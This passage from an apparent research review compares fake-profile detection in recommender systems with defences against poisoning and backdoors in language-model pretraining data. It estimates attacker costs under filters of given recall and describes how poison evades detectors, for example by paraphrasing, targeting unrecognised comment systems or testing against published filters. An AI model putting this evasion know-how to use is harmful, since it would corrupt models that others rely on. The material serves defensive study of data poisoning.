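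| Llama 3 | 92.7% | 0.7% | 56% | 91.6% | 2.3% | 29% |
| SemanticShield | 100% | 0.07% | 93% | 99.7% | 0.5% | 66% |

SemanticShield is clearly the best of these detectors. On news data, it caught 99.4% of fake profiles, and about 81% of the profiles it flagged were fake. On clothing data, about a third of the customers it flagged were genuine. Most of the other detectors caught a respectable share of fakes but raised so many false alarms that an operator could hardly act on the results.

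The averages also hide large differences between attacks. DGA-MFCA caught every random-attack profile in the film data and none in the news or clothing data. GAGE caught every bandwagon profile in the film data but no random-attack ones. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect could not rely on either method. However, Li and colleagues ran these competing methods themselves, and the original developers might have chosen better settings.

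SemanticShield's main advantage in this comparison is that Li and colleagues trained it on fakes from the same six attacks, though with different fake users. It also caught between 96.7% and 100% of the fakes from two attacks that were not in its training data, which is good evidence that it learned more than how to detect those six. But none of these attacks was designed to pick items that a language model would rate as a plausible combination. Gu and colleagues' simulated shoppers, described earlier, choose products to suit an invented person, so they would be a much harder test.

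### What disguise costs the attacker

Williams hoped that detection would help even if attackers could evade it. The known attacks work well because researchers designed them around the recommendation algorithms, so a profile that differs from those designs should be less effective. An attacker would then need more profiles, and a larger attack is easier to notice.

His experiments gave this argument little support. In one disguise, he added a little random noise to the filler ratings, and in another, he raised or lowered all of a profile's filler ratings together. For short profiles in a 1% average push attack, both disguises reduced the classifier's recall by more than 37%. Yet on a system without detection, the disguised attacks moved predictions nearly as far as the originals. A third disguise, giving the target a 4 instead of a 5, weakened the attack and hardly affected detection.

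These disguises required no new information and barely weakened the attacks. Williams got better results by combining the classifier with a rule, like the one in Lam and Riedl's system, that reduces the similarity of users who have few films in common. With both in place, the largest shift from any of these attacks was 0.06 points, compared with 0.86 on the basic system. He warned that the combination might not work as well against profiles full of popular films, which share more films with genuine users.

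Filling fake profiles with popular items would also weaken the likelihood test, without necessarily making an attack less effective. In one of Gu and colleagues' six comparisons, an average attack that used popular items as filler was the most successful of the simple attacks.

In *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems*, Cheng and Hurley (2009) challenged the assumption behind PCA detection that fake profiles resemble each other. They designed an attack on recommenders that group similar profiles together, and found that the most suitable fakes had little in common, so the attacker did not have to give up effectiveness for diversity. With some further disguise, these fakes escaped PCA detection and still worked. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' tests on films, the PCA detector caught 53% of random profiles and 75% of bandwagon profiles, but none from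 the four attacks that used machine learning.

An attacker who disguises fake profiles may also need data that outsiders rarely have in order to imitate genuine users well. Simulating shoppers with a language model avoids the need for that data.

### How far to trust the scores

Almost all these scores come from tests on attacks that researchers generated themselves. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Recommendation*, explain that researchers need data containing fake users to study defences, and real systems do not readily provide it. They also note that attacks built with a single fixed strategy are likely to be detected. A high score against such an attack may mean only that the detector has learned patterns specific to that strategy.

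Some profiles labeled genuine may also be fake. Williams assumed that nobody had attacked MovieLens before he added his fakes. If that was wrong, his classifier was trained to treat some attackers' profiles as genuine, and each one it correctly flagged was counted as an error. The assumption is plausible for a film site run by researchers, but much less so for Amazon reviews.

Many tests also use very few fakes. A 1% attack on Williams's dataset is nine profiles, so missing one in a single run reduces recall by 11 points. Li and colleagues describe a news dataset with 50,000 users, and 1% of that would be 500 fakes. But nearly all their detection rates on news are multiples of one-sixtieth, as they are on films, where 1% of the users is 60. This suggests they used about 60 fakes on news as well, perhaps with a smaller sample of users.

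Precision also depends on how common fakes are, which an operator does not know in advance. If SemanticShield kept the same error rates but there were only one fake per thousand genuine users, its precision would fall from 66% to 16% on clothing and from 93% to 59% on films. A test with 1% fakes can make a detector look far more useful than it would be on a site where attacks are rare.

Finally, the purpose of detecting fake profiles is to protect recommendations, but researchers don't always measure how well it does so. Li and colleagues checked how often the top 50 recommendations included an item that the user had actually chosen. For films, the attacks reduced this measure by less than 1%, and removing the accounts that SemanticShield flagged recovered about half of the loss. For news, the measure was slightly lower after the flagged accounts were removed than during the attack. These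 figures measure general recommendation quality, which the attackers were not trying to damage. They do not show how often the promoted items still appeared.

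## Which detection methods carry over to web text

A crawled page has no ratings and often no account behind it, so a developer who wants to apply fake-profile detection methods to a pretraining corpus has to find other signals. The table pairs five detection methods for recommender systems with their closest counterparts for text.

| On a recommender | On web text | Signal it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
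| Component analysis | Spectral signatures in a model's representations | Poison that stands out and is fairly common | Poor for a whole corpus |
| Profile similarity | Near-duplicate removal | Repeated wording | Cheap and useful, but paraphrasing defeats it |
| Bursts of ratings | Comparison of crawls | The date when text appeared | Plausible for rare phrases only |
| Target-item analysis | Search for phrases with odd continuations | Many texts with one target | Better for backdoors than for opinions |
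| Account history | Provenance of domains and authors | A record of who published the text | Promising against comments, weaker against an attacker's own sites |

### How accurate does a filter have to be?

Suppose a detector catches 99% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine items. If a shop has 10,000 profiles and 3% of them are fake, the detector flags 297 fakes and 97 genuine customers, so 75% of the profiles it flags are fake. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, which is 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. With 250 poisoned documents in that corpus, the same detector would catch about 248 of them and flag 2.6 million clean ones, so about one in 10,500 flagged documents would be poisoned.

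False alarms are less of a problem in pretraining than in a recommender system, because a developer can discard every document the detector flags. Pretraining can easily spare 1% of its documents, whereas a shop can't throw out 1% of its customers. The *CuraWeb* developers discarded about a third of the documents that reached their quality-scoring step. Precision still matters if someone has to read the flagged documents or wants to identify the attacker. It also matters if the false alarms fall mostly on one subject, since the filter would then remove legitimate text that would counteract the poison.

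Recall is more important because it sets the attacker's price. If a filter removes a fraction ρ of the poison, the attacker needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many placements to get the same number of documents through. The earlier cost formula becomes

cost = c · n / [p · (1 − ρ)] + F

A detector with 50% recall only doubles the number of placements an attacker needs, while 90% recall multiplies it by ten and 99% by a hundred. At 90% recall, the earlier estimate for planting 250 short comments rises from 6,300 pages to 63,000, and the cost rises to between $3,200 and $63,000.

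Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because so little poison is enough. That is true if the attacker can plant far more than necessary. But if exactly 250 gibberish documents reached the filter, a recall of 60% would probably defeat the attack, because it would leave 100 documents, which Souly and colleagues found were too few.

The same filter can therefore stop a small attack and fail against a large one. If 10,000 poisoned documents reach a filter with 90% recall, 1,000 get through, four times as many as the gibberish attack needed. This may help explain why *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation between a filter's recall and how often the backdoor still worked after filtering.

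The formula also assumes that recall stays the same when the attacker adapts. Souly and colleagues point out that the developer has an advantage because the attacker must choose the poison before the developer decides how to inspect it. The advantage shrinks if the developer uses a published filter, because the attacker can test the poison against that filter before posting it.

### Spectral signatures

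The component analysis used on recommenders compares every pair of users. For 260 million documents, that would mean about 34 quadrillion pairs. Spectral signature detection avoids this by using a model's representations, the lists of numbers in which the model summarises each document internally. In the original method, the developer trains a model on the suspect data, takes each document's representation R(x), and subtracts the average representation R̄. The developer then finds the direction v along which the documents vary most, and scores each document by how far it lies along that direction:

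score(x) = [(R(x) − R̄) · v]²

Spectral signatures flag the documents with the highest scores, whereas component analysis on a recommender flags the profiles with the lowest. Spectral signatures fail when there is too little poison to form a leading pattern, and component analysis fails when fakes are too common.

A simplified calculation shows how serious this is for a web corpus. Suppose poison makes up a fraction ε of the documents and lies a distance Δ from the clean average. It adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in its direction. To dominate, this must exceed the variance σ² of the clean documents along their own main direction, so roughly

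Δ > σ / √(ε(1 − ε))

At a poison rate of 5%, the poison must lie 4.6 standard deviations from the average to be detected. For 250 documents in 260 million, it must lie about 1,000 standard deviations away. Using several directions reduces the required distance. Examining one subject at a time also reduces it, because the poison makes up a larger share of the documents on its subject than of the whole corpus, but the developer would have to examine the right subject.

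The method also takes a lot of compute. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running the model over the text without training takes two. Extracting representations from the finished model would add a third to the compute used for training, and the developer would then have to train again without the suspect text. A separate model with 100 million parameters could process the corpus with about 0.3% of the compute needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model, but the smaller model's representations might not separate the poison from clean text.

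Tests on computer code show that spectral signatures can work when the poison contains a trigger and is common. Le and colleagues poisoned 1% to 10% of a code dataset. In one attack at 5%, the backdoor still worked every time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.3% of the time with better ones. Each setting removed 10% or 15% of the data, and testing 252 combinations of attacks and settings took 1,260 hours on A100 processors. Nobody could repeat a full pretraining run that many times to find the right settings.

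Detection works much worse when the poison has no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested detection methods on an attack that replaces secure code with insecure code that does the same job. With 60 poisoned examples among 1,200, spectral signatures found about 17 of them at best and wrongly flagged about 100 clean examples. By the price formula, the attacker would need only 1.4 times as many placements to make up for the examples removed. Activation clustering, a related method that groups examples by their effect on the model's internal activity, was unstable. One version labelled 61% of a clean dataset as poisoned.

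Semgrep, a program that checks code for known security flaws, did better than either method. It flagged 80 clean examples and found 35 of the 60 poisoned ones, so an attacker would need 2.4 times as many placements to get the same number past it. Semgrep has an advantage because it checks for the harm itself, whereas the other methods check for statistical oddity. Doing the same for claims about printers or vaccines would require a fact-checker that could read billions of pages, and existing filters don't check facts.

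General anomaly detectors have also struggled with natural-looking text. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers tried three of them, plus a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most versions found no poison, and the most promising one missed more than half. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues designed poison that survived 11 defences, including spectral signatures. They told a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, had it write terse answers to ordinary questions, and then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target. This result is weak evidence about pretraining, though, because most of their datasets were entirely poisoned and the attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned.

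### Near-duplicate removal

Profiles that closely resemble each other are suspicious on a recommender, but similarity is poor evidence of an attack on web text because honest websites copy one another all the time. It can still be a good reason to delete text, since developers want to remove duplicates anyway and don't have to decide whether anyone planted them. Software can find duplicates without comparing every pair of documents. It gives each document a short code, designed so that similar texts usually have matching codes, and compares only the texts whose codes match. This requires no language model, and the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the size of the corpus.

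However, comparing whole pages misses repeated comments. Two unrelated 500-word articles with the same 38-word comment share only about 4% of their combined text. This may be one reason duplicate removal made no difference when Graf and colleagues tried it.

Comparing individual comments or paragraphs would be much more effective against an attacker who repeats the same texts. Keeping only one copy of each of the 40 texts in Graf and colleagues' brand experiments, for example, would have cut a dose of 520,000 poisoned tokens to about 2,000.

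The attacker could evade near-duplicate removal by wording every comment differently, and Graf and colleagues note that language models make this easy. Hu and colleagues did something similar for their agent backdoor, combining 20 technical fields, 500 topics in each field and 50 writing styles, such as forum answers and changelogs, to produce 500,000 different documents. The backdoor still worked. Near-duplicate removal is worth using because it takes so little compute, but its recall against a careful attacker could be close to zero.

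### Comparing crawls

A recommender records when each rating arrived, so a sudden run of top ratings is easy to see. A web page has no such log, but comparing two crawls of the same page shows which text appeared between them. Graf and colleagues suggest using these comparisons as a temporal check and treating pages with new user-submitted text as higher risk, but they did not test the idea.

To make the comparison, the developer has to keep the earlier crawl, match pages by address and find the differences. This mainly requires storage and data transfer, and it can be done without a language model. Pages that the crawler has visited only once can't be compared.

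New text is a weak sign of an attack because honest people post comments too. A burst is more informative if the same phrase appears on many pages at once. Suppose an attacker spreads 250 documents over 12 crawls, or about 21 per crawl. If no honest page contains the trigger phrase, its count jumps from zero to 21, which a developer could notice. If each crawl normally contains 10,000 new comments praising the same printer, the count varies by about 100 by chance, and 21 extra comments don't stand out. A patient attacker can also post more slowly, which a shiller who wants to sell a product this month usually can't do.

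A developer could also compare two successive crawls and keep only the comments that appear in both, which would give moderators time to delete spam. This resembles the delay that Carlini and colleagues recommended for Wikipedia snapshots. Spam that no moderator reads would still get through.

### Searching for a shared target

Target-item analysis works on a recommender because a shop has a list of its items and can check each one for suspicious ratings. A corpus has no such list, since any phrase could be a trigger. The developer would have to search for phrases that are followed by unusual text. A trigger that always precedes gibberish should stand out, but so will plenty of harmless text, such as copyright notices and software licences, which continue in the same way wherever they appear.

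Hu and colleagues argue that their agent poison leaves little for filters to detect because it is written as ordinary prose. But each document had to link the trigger to a command that downloads a program from the attacker's web address, so the same address would recur in documents on thousands of unrelated topics. Installation commands for popular software also recur across the web, so a developer would still have to check who controls the address, but that is much easier than checking every document.

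Planted opinions are harder to detect because people often praise popular products in similar words. Obscure products may again be an exception, since a thousand comments about a little-known printer, scattered across cooking and travel sites, would look strange to anyone who searched for its name.

Such searches need an index of the corpus. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes an attempt to index the FineWeb corpus to find problematic content. According to the paper, earlier research relied on small samples, including one study that examined only 1% of Common Crawl's files, about 81 gigabytes, because of limited hardware. An index makes it quick to look up a known phrase, but someone still has to decide which phrases to look up.

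Researchers have automated part of this for assistants that retrieve documents before answering a question. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents a detector called TRACE, which calculates how much each word in the retrieved documents influences the model's answer. If the same influential words keep appearing in different documents, TRACE flags the collection as poisoned, and the words can reveal the answer the attacker wanted. TRACE is the closest counterpart to target-item analysis. However, unpoisoned documents that correctly answer a question also tend to agree. The calculation also requires running a model backwards as well as forwards, so it suits a handful of documents about one question better than a scan of billions.

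A developer who has already noticed a strange answer can use data attribution to look for the documents that may have caused it. One approach uses the model's gradients, which describe how training on a document would change the parameters. Another searches for documents that share words with the answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) says that earlier comparisons conflict, with text search doing better than gradient methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. Text search is a sensible place to start because it takes far less compute, but it will miss poison like that of Draganov and colleagues, which never mentions its target.

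### Scanning the trained model

A developer can also look for a backdoor in the trained model. The computation required then depends on the size of the model instead of the corpus. There are also few models to check, so false alarms are easier to investigate.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for triggers and needs no information about what the backdoor does. It first prompts the model with the special markers of its chat format, which can make the model reproduce fragments of its training data. Backdoored models tend to reproduce poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then tests fragments as possible triggers. A real trigger usually draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so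 the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole phrase.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner was less reliable on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies. The scanner also needs the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's service.

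Belief manipulation has no trigger for a scanner to detect. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test of a publicly released trigger scanner on 18 models whose poisoned behaviour depended on the task rather than a particular phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, and their median suspicion score was slightly lower than that of the clean models. But the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the planted content, and someone who knew what bias to look for might have recognised it.

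Even with a trigger, a poisoned model may seldom produce outputs that show the poisoning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found only one relevant output among 512 sampled from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. At that rate, 10,000 samples would contain about 20, so the greater difficulty is recognising them. In that study, comparing the suspect model with another model made the one relevant output stand out.

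*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that examines a model's parameters, without running the model, and ranks the words and word pieces most likely to belong to a trigger. The top-ranked candidate was correct for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small fine-tuned models. An attacker who knew about the method reduced its success to 0 out of 16 by controlling which parts of the model changed during training. Someone who can only post text on the web could not do that, so this failure matters less for pretraining poison.

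But these results may not carry over to poison that entered during pretraining. Khilar studied fine-tuned models, and Microsoft's tests also included several kinds of fine-tuning. In pretraining, the poison is mixed with billions of clean documents, so the model may not memorise it as well. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiments, phrases that resembled the trigger rarely activated the backdoor, so one sign that Microsoft's scanner relies on may be missing.

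If a scan finds the trigger, the developer can search the corpus for it, remove the documents that contain it and look for other text from the same sources. Combining the methods this way takes much less work than checking every phrase in the corpus.

### Where the text came from

An operator who distrusts a profile can check the account's age and its other ratings. This record is weaker for web text. A domain has an owner, an age and other pages, but a comment appears on someone else's domain and benefits from that site's reputation. Many commenters are anonymous, and the text extractor may discard any name or date attached to the comment.

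Records of origin have nonetheless helped researchers find hostile text in a real archive. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl that came from crawler traps and a data-poisoning service. People had disclosed three of the web addresses on Reddit, so the researchers could look them up instead of detecting the documents from their wording. Looking up an address takes almost no effort, but a list of known addresses won't find documents from an attacker who keeps their addresses secret.

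Graf and colleagues propose a broader kind of provenance-aware filtering, in which developers flag or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Based on their scans, dropping all such pages would remove only about 0.8% of crawled pages, less than the 1% of clean documents lost in the example above. The loss could be larger if these pages pass the other filters more often than most. Attackers could also register accounts, so the filter would make attacks harder but not prevent them.

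Their other proposal is comment-aware extraction, which treats comments separately from the main article. A developer could keep the article and either delete all the comments or hold them to stricter standards. Separating them adds little work because the extractor already has to interpret the page's structure, but deleting every comment discards useful discussions, such as answers to technical questions.

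Comment-aware extraction also shows why average recall can be misleading. WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments, so an extractor that recognised only WordPress comments would remove roughly 85% of comments planted at random. By the formula, the attacker would need almost seven times as many placements. But an attacker who knew the extractor recognised only WordPress would post only on other systems, and the extractor would catch nothing. The attack would become harder only when suitable pages on those systems became scarce.

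Graf and colleagues did not test comment-aware extraction, provenance-aware filtering or temporal checks against poison. *RefinedGAW* already leaves comments out of its corpus, so at least comment-aware extraction is practical, but it does not measure the effect on an attack. Researchers could test each defence without training a model by planting comments in saved pages, as Graf and colleagues did, applying the defence and counting how many of those comments remain. They would also need to let the attacker change tactics after learning which defence was in use.

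Graf and colleagues also suggest that websites should require accounts, limit how fast people can post, and flag repetitive comments. About 79% of the pages in their scan that accept comments without an account run on WordPress. A stricter default setting in WordPress could therefore protect many corpora, including those whose developers do no filtering of their own.

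## Limiting an attacker's influence without finding the fakes

An operator who can't tell fake profiles from genuine ones can still limit how much a few profiles can change everyone else's recommendations. The limit also applies to honest newcomers, so these defences usually lose some useful information.

### Recommending from groups instead of individuals

A nearest-neighbour system is easy to attack partly because a few fakes can take over a user's small set of neighbours. Williams and colleagues tried replacing individual neighbours with groups, using probabilistic latent semantic analysis (PLSA). This method assumes that a number of hidden tastes, z, explain who rates what. It models the probability of finding user u together with item i as

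P(u, i) = Σ P(z) · P(u | z) · P(i | z)

The model sums over tastes, and training adjusts the probabilities to best fit the ratings. The system puts each user in every group whose taste fits them well enough and predicts from the groups' combined profiles, so a fake profile has to shift a whole group to affect predictions.

Williams and colleagues tested 30 such groups against the segment attack on horror fans. Small attacks shifted the fans' predictions less than in an item-based system. Above an attack size of about 5%, the shift stopped growing, while it kept growing in the item-based system. Predictions without an attack were no worse. Yan and Van Roy add that PLSA behaves like their linear systems when it has enough data of the right kind, so a version of their limit on average distortion should apply. But the segment attack was designed to beat item-based systems, and Cheng and Hurley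 later designed an attack specifically for recommenders that group similar users.

Robust statistics offers another approach. Matrix factorisation usually minimises squared error, so a rating that is four points off counts 16 times as much as one that is one point off. M-estimators reduce the influence of such outliers. Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl (2007), in *Robust collaborative filtering*, built them into matrix factorisation and concluded that the recommendations could be better than those of existing algorithms, but that M-estimators added no significant stability. One likely reason is that fake ratings of an obscure item are not outliers. If 17 people give a film a 3 and 25 bots give it a 5, the median is 5 and the honest ratings appear to be the outliers.

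A language model also learns from its data as a whole, but that doesn't protect it from a backdoor whose trigger never appears in honest text.

### Earning influence through accuracy

The influence limiter, which Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami introduced in 2007, gives a new account almost no influence and lets it earn more by improving predictions. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes how it works for a single user. The system records how much each rater changed the predicted rating of each item for that user. When the user later rates the item, the system checks whether the change made the prediction better or worse, and raises or lowers the balance that limits the rater's influence.

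The operator chooses c and n, and every account starts with a balance of c/n. The system scales down each rating so that the rater cannot lose more than its balance, even in the worst outcome. No account can do more than c/n in net harm, so n fake accounts can do at most c in total.

Suppose that 1 means T likes an item and 0 means T dislikes it, and that harm is the increase in squared error. With c = 1 and n = 100, a new account starts with a balance of 0.01. It gives a 1 to an item with a predicted rating of 0.5, and the system moves the prediction only to 0.51. If T dislikes the item, the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.26 and the account loses its balance. If T likes it, the balance nearly doubles. After eight such successes, the account could move a prediction from 0.5 to 1.

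Because the balance grows so quickly, honest raters lose little. Resnick and Sami proved that the information the system discards from each rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). They also proved that any system with the same guarantee must discard about that much in the worst case, because an informed rater's first few ratings look just like lucky guesses. No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, since it would have to ignore everybody. This is a problem for the open web, where anonymous authors can create as many identities as they like.

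The guarantee covers total harm across all items, so it may not stop someone from pushing a single product. In the example, raising an unwanted item from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.75 to the squared error, which is less than the combined balance of 1 held by 100 fake accounts. Reducing c to 0.1 would limit the prediction to 0.59, but an honest rater would then need eleven successes instead of eight. An attacker could also build a larger balance by rating other items honestly, then use it on the target, though the site would have gained about as much from the honest ratings as it lost.

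Resnick and Sami also acknowledge that the limiter measures only a rating's immediate effect, so an attacker might enter ratings that do damage through later predictions.

### Which web text can be checked later?

The limiter depends on T eventually rating the item, and most web text never gets a comparable check. If a page recommends one printer over another, the developer gets no later evidence of whether the recommendation was right. Agreement with other pages is a poor substitute, because an attacker can plant those too.

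A developer could instead reward websites whose text helps a model predict a trusted set of documents. This would penalise sites full of gibberish, but a backdoor need not affect predictions on documents that lack the trigger, so the site that planted it might not be penalised. A site could also earn a good score with useful articles and then use its influence to promote a product.

Dated forecasts are closer to ratings, because a site that predicts election results or the weather builds up a record that a developer can score. But a good record on the weather doesn't show that the site is reliable about printers, and if the developer kept a separate balance for each subject, they would never get a score for most subjects.

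Code and formal proofs allow stronger checks. A developer can run a program's tests, or give a proof to a checker such as Lean, which accepts it only if every step follows. The developer can then discard each document that fails, without relying on reputations. But insecure code can pass every functional test, as it would in the attack that Improta studied. A proof checker also doesn't check the ordinary-language comments around a formal statement, which end up in the training data too. These checks protect a model's mathematics and programming much better than its opinions.

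### When fakes vouch for each other

Trust-weighted recommendation also rewards accuracy, but it can make an attack worse. O'Donovan and Smyth, in *Is Trust Robust?*, calculated how far to trust each user on each item. They had the user act as the sole neighbour for other users and counted how often the resulting predictions came close to those users' real ratings. The recommender then combined this trust score t with the usual similarity s:

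weight = 2 · s · t / (s + t)

Without an attack, trust weighting reduced the prediction error by 22%. O'Donovan and Smyth then used average-attack profiles to push *Toy Story*, with fakes numbering up to 15% of the profiles. All the fakes had given the film a 5, so they predicted each other's ratings perfectly and earned higher trust than genuine users. At the largest attack size, the predicted rating rose about twice as far as it did without trust weighting.

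The remedy was to choose which profiles act as judges. Under the largest attack, an ordinary recommender's prediction rose by 0.8 points. The trust-weighted system's prediction rose by about 0.6 with 100 randomly chosen profiles as judges, and by only 0.2 with 100 profiles known to be genuine. O'Donovan and Smyth highlight the last result, a 75% reduction compared with the ordinary recommender, but an operator who could reliably identify genuine profiles would already have solved much of the problem. Using the oldest accounts as judges is more practical, though a patient attacker can open accounts early.

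A developer who trusts websites because other websites agree with them or link to them has the same problem. The developer needs to judge websites against sources from outside the crawl, such as a list of reference works that people have checked.

### Trusted text on obscure subjects

Obscure films were the easiest to push in the user-based experiments, so Lam and Riedl advised operators to get ratings for new items from a trusted source. They suggested professional critics, trusted volunteers or filterbots (programs that rate every item automatically). They did not test this advice, but it could help in principle. If a film has 17 genuine ratings and 25 fake ones, adding 33 trusted ratings reduces the fake share of its ratings from 60% to 33%. On a nearest-neighbour system, the trusted raters must also resemble ordinary users closely enough to be chosen as neighbours.

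The equivalent in pretraining is to add reliable text on subjects the web barely covers. In the earlier simple mixture model, 2,250 trusted documents about an otherwise unknown product would reduce the weight of 250 poisoned ones to 10%.

The developer doesn't know which product an attacker will choose, though, so they would have to cover all the likely ones. Writing 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each for a million obscure subjects would produce 100 billion tokens. That is only 1.7% of the text prepared for Olmo 3's main pretraining stage, so training on it would take little extra compute, but someone would have to produce 100 million accurate documents. An attacker's 250 poisoned documents about one of these subjects would still have a weight of 71% against the 100 accurate ones. Seeding makes more sense for a shorter list of subjects where a false claim would be dangerous, such as rare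 medicines.

Reference text does little against backdoors, because a developer can't write it about a trigger they don't know. Clarke and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments even suggest that clean examples without the trigger can strengthen a backdoor.

### Caps, weights and the order of training

A developer can also cap how much text each website contributes. This works against someone who fills one site with thousands of pages, but not against someone who leaves one comment on each of 250 sites. For comments, a limit on the type of text makes more sense. Keeping a random tenth of all comments would force an attacker to plant ten times as many, but it would also discard 90% of the honest ones. Resnick and Sami prefer limits that rise with a contributor's track record because fixed limits discard more good information. A corpus developer may have to accept fixed limits if there are no later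 outcomes to score contributors against.

Large projects already weight their sources, but to improve quality rather than security. A developer who repeats the best pages in training, as Olmo 3's developers did, could remove the comments from the extra copies. Repetition would then give planted comments no extra influence, and the training data would still include each honest comment once.

Training order may matter as well, since clean text late in pretraining could weaken the effects of poisoned text seen earlier. Developers of models such as Olmo 3 already save selected text for that stage, mainly to improve the model's abilities, so the practice works at scale without sacrificing quality.

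### Voting among separately trained models

Unlike the methods discussed so far, certified defences guarantee that a particular answer will survive an attack. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k partitions, trains a separate classifier on each, and takes a vote among them. It assigns each example to a partition using a hash function, which turns the example's content into a number. Because the assignment depends only on that content, adding one poisoned example changes one partition and therefore at most one vote.

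Suppose 100 classifiers vote on an image, with 71 choosing "cat" and 20 choosing "dog". Each poisoned example can at best turn one vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", which narrows the gap by two. After 25 such changes, "cat" still wins by 46 to 45. In general, with n₁ votes for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the result is safe against any

r ≤ (n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2

added examples, whatever they contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the attacker needs poisoned training data to make the trigger work.

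The guarantee is much stronger on easy tasks. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi's classifiers could withstand more than 500 inserted images for at least half of the test images. The equivalent number was only 20 for traffic signs and nine for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Hard tasks need more examples per classifier, which leaves fewer classifiers to vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by letting the subsets overlap in a controlled way.

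There may be a limit to such improvements. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get a case right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. Partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit if it uses the most data-efficient learner. If a product appears in one of every million documents, a learner needs around a million documents to see it mentioned once. With a corpus of 260 million documents, a defence could then tolerate at most a few hundred poisoned ones, about as many as there are honest pages on the product. If the conjecture is right, obscure subjects are vulnerable under any training method. That is a better reason to expect this weakness in language models than the results on 22 films.

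### Certified recommenders

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied voting to recommenders. It trained up to 100,000 small recommenders, each on a random subset of users, and recommended the items that received the most votes from them. Smaller subsets are more likely to contain no fakes. If ten fakes join 943 genuine users, about 9% of random subsets of 200 users are free of fakes, compared with 58% of subsets of 50. But a recommender trained on only 50 users is likely to be less accurate.

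Without an attack, the vote made little difference to recommendation quality. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, 33.3% of the top ten recommendations from the item-based version were films the user had rated in the held-out data, compared with 33.1% for a single system. The main drawback is having to train so many recommenders.

PORE guarantees that a minimum number of a user's original recommendations will remain after an attack. This protects against sabotage of the whole system, but if nine of ten recommendations remain, an attacker's product can still take the remaining slot. Jia and colleagues leave guarantees against push attacks to future work.

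### Certified language models

Voting is harder for a language model because each token it produces affects the next. Forcing a particular harmful answer is also harder than just changing the answer, so *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) certifies robustness to each attack separately. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply, with 12 votes for "Sorry", eight for "I" and none for "Sure". An attacker can replace "Sorry" with "I" by changing three votes, but must change eight to make "Sure" the outright winner.

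In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of tool use among 500 copies of a model with a billion parameters. For the median request, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples to make the vote select a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Comparing the ensemble with one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples would better show how much accuracy is lost by partitioning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

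Voting can also help where the guarantee does not apply. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data used for preference training, far more than a vote among 20 models can certify against. For one model and one target, Tesla, voting cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. A vote suppresses behaviour that each model shows only some of the time, which may explain the drop.

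These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started as copies of the same pretrained model, so all of them could inherit a backdoor from its web data and vote for the attacker's chosen output.

### Partitioned pretraining

Protecting against web poison would require pretraining the models separately. To guarantee that 250 poisoned documents could not change an answer, a developer would need at least 501 models, all in agreement. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens among them gives each about 12 billion, enough for a model with 600 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments was that size. No developer would accept such a loss of ability in a general assistant.

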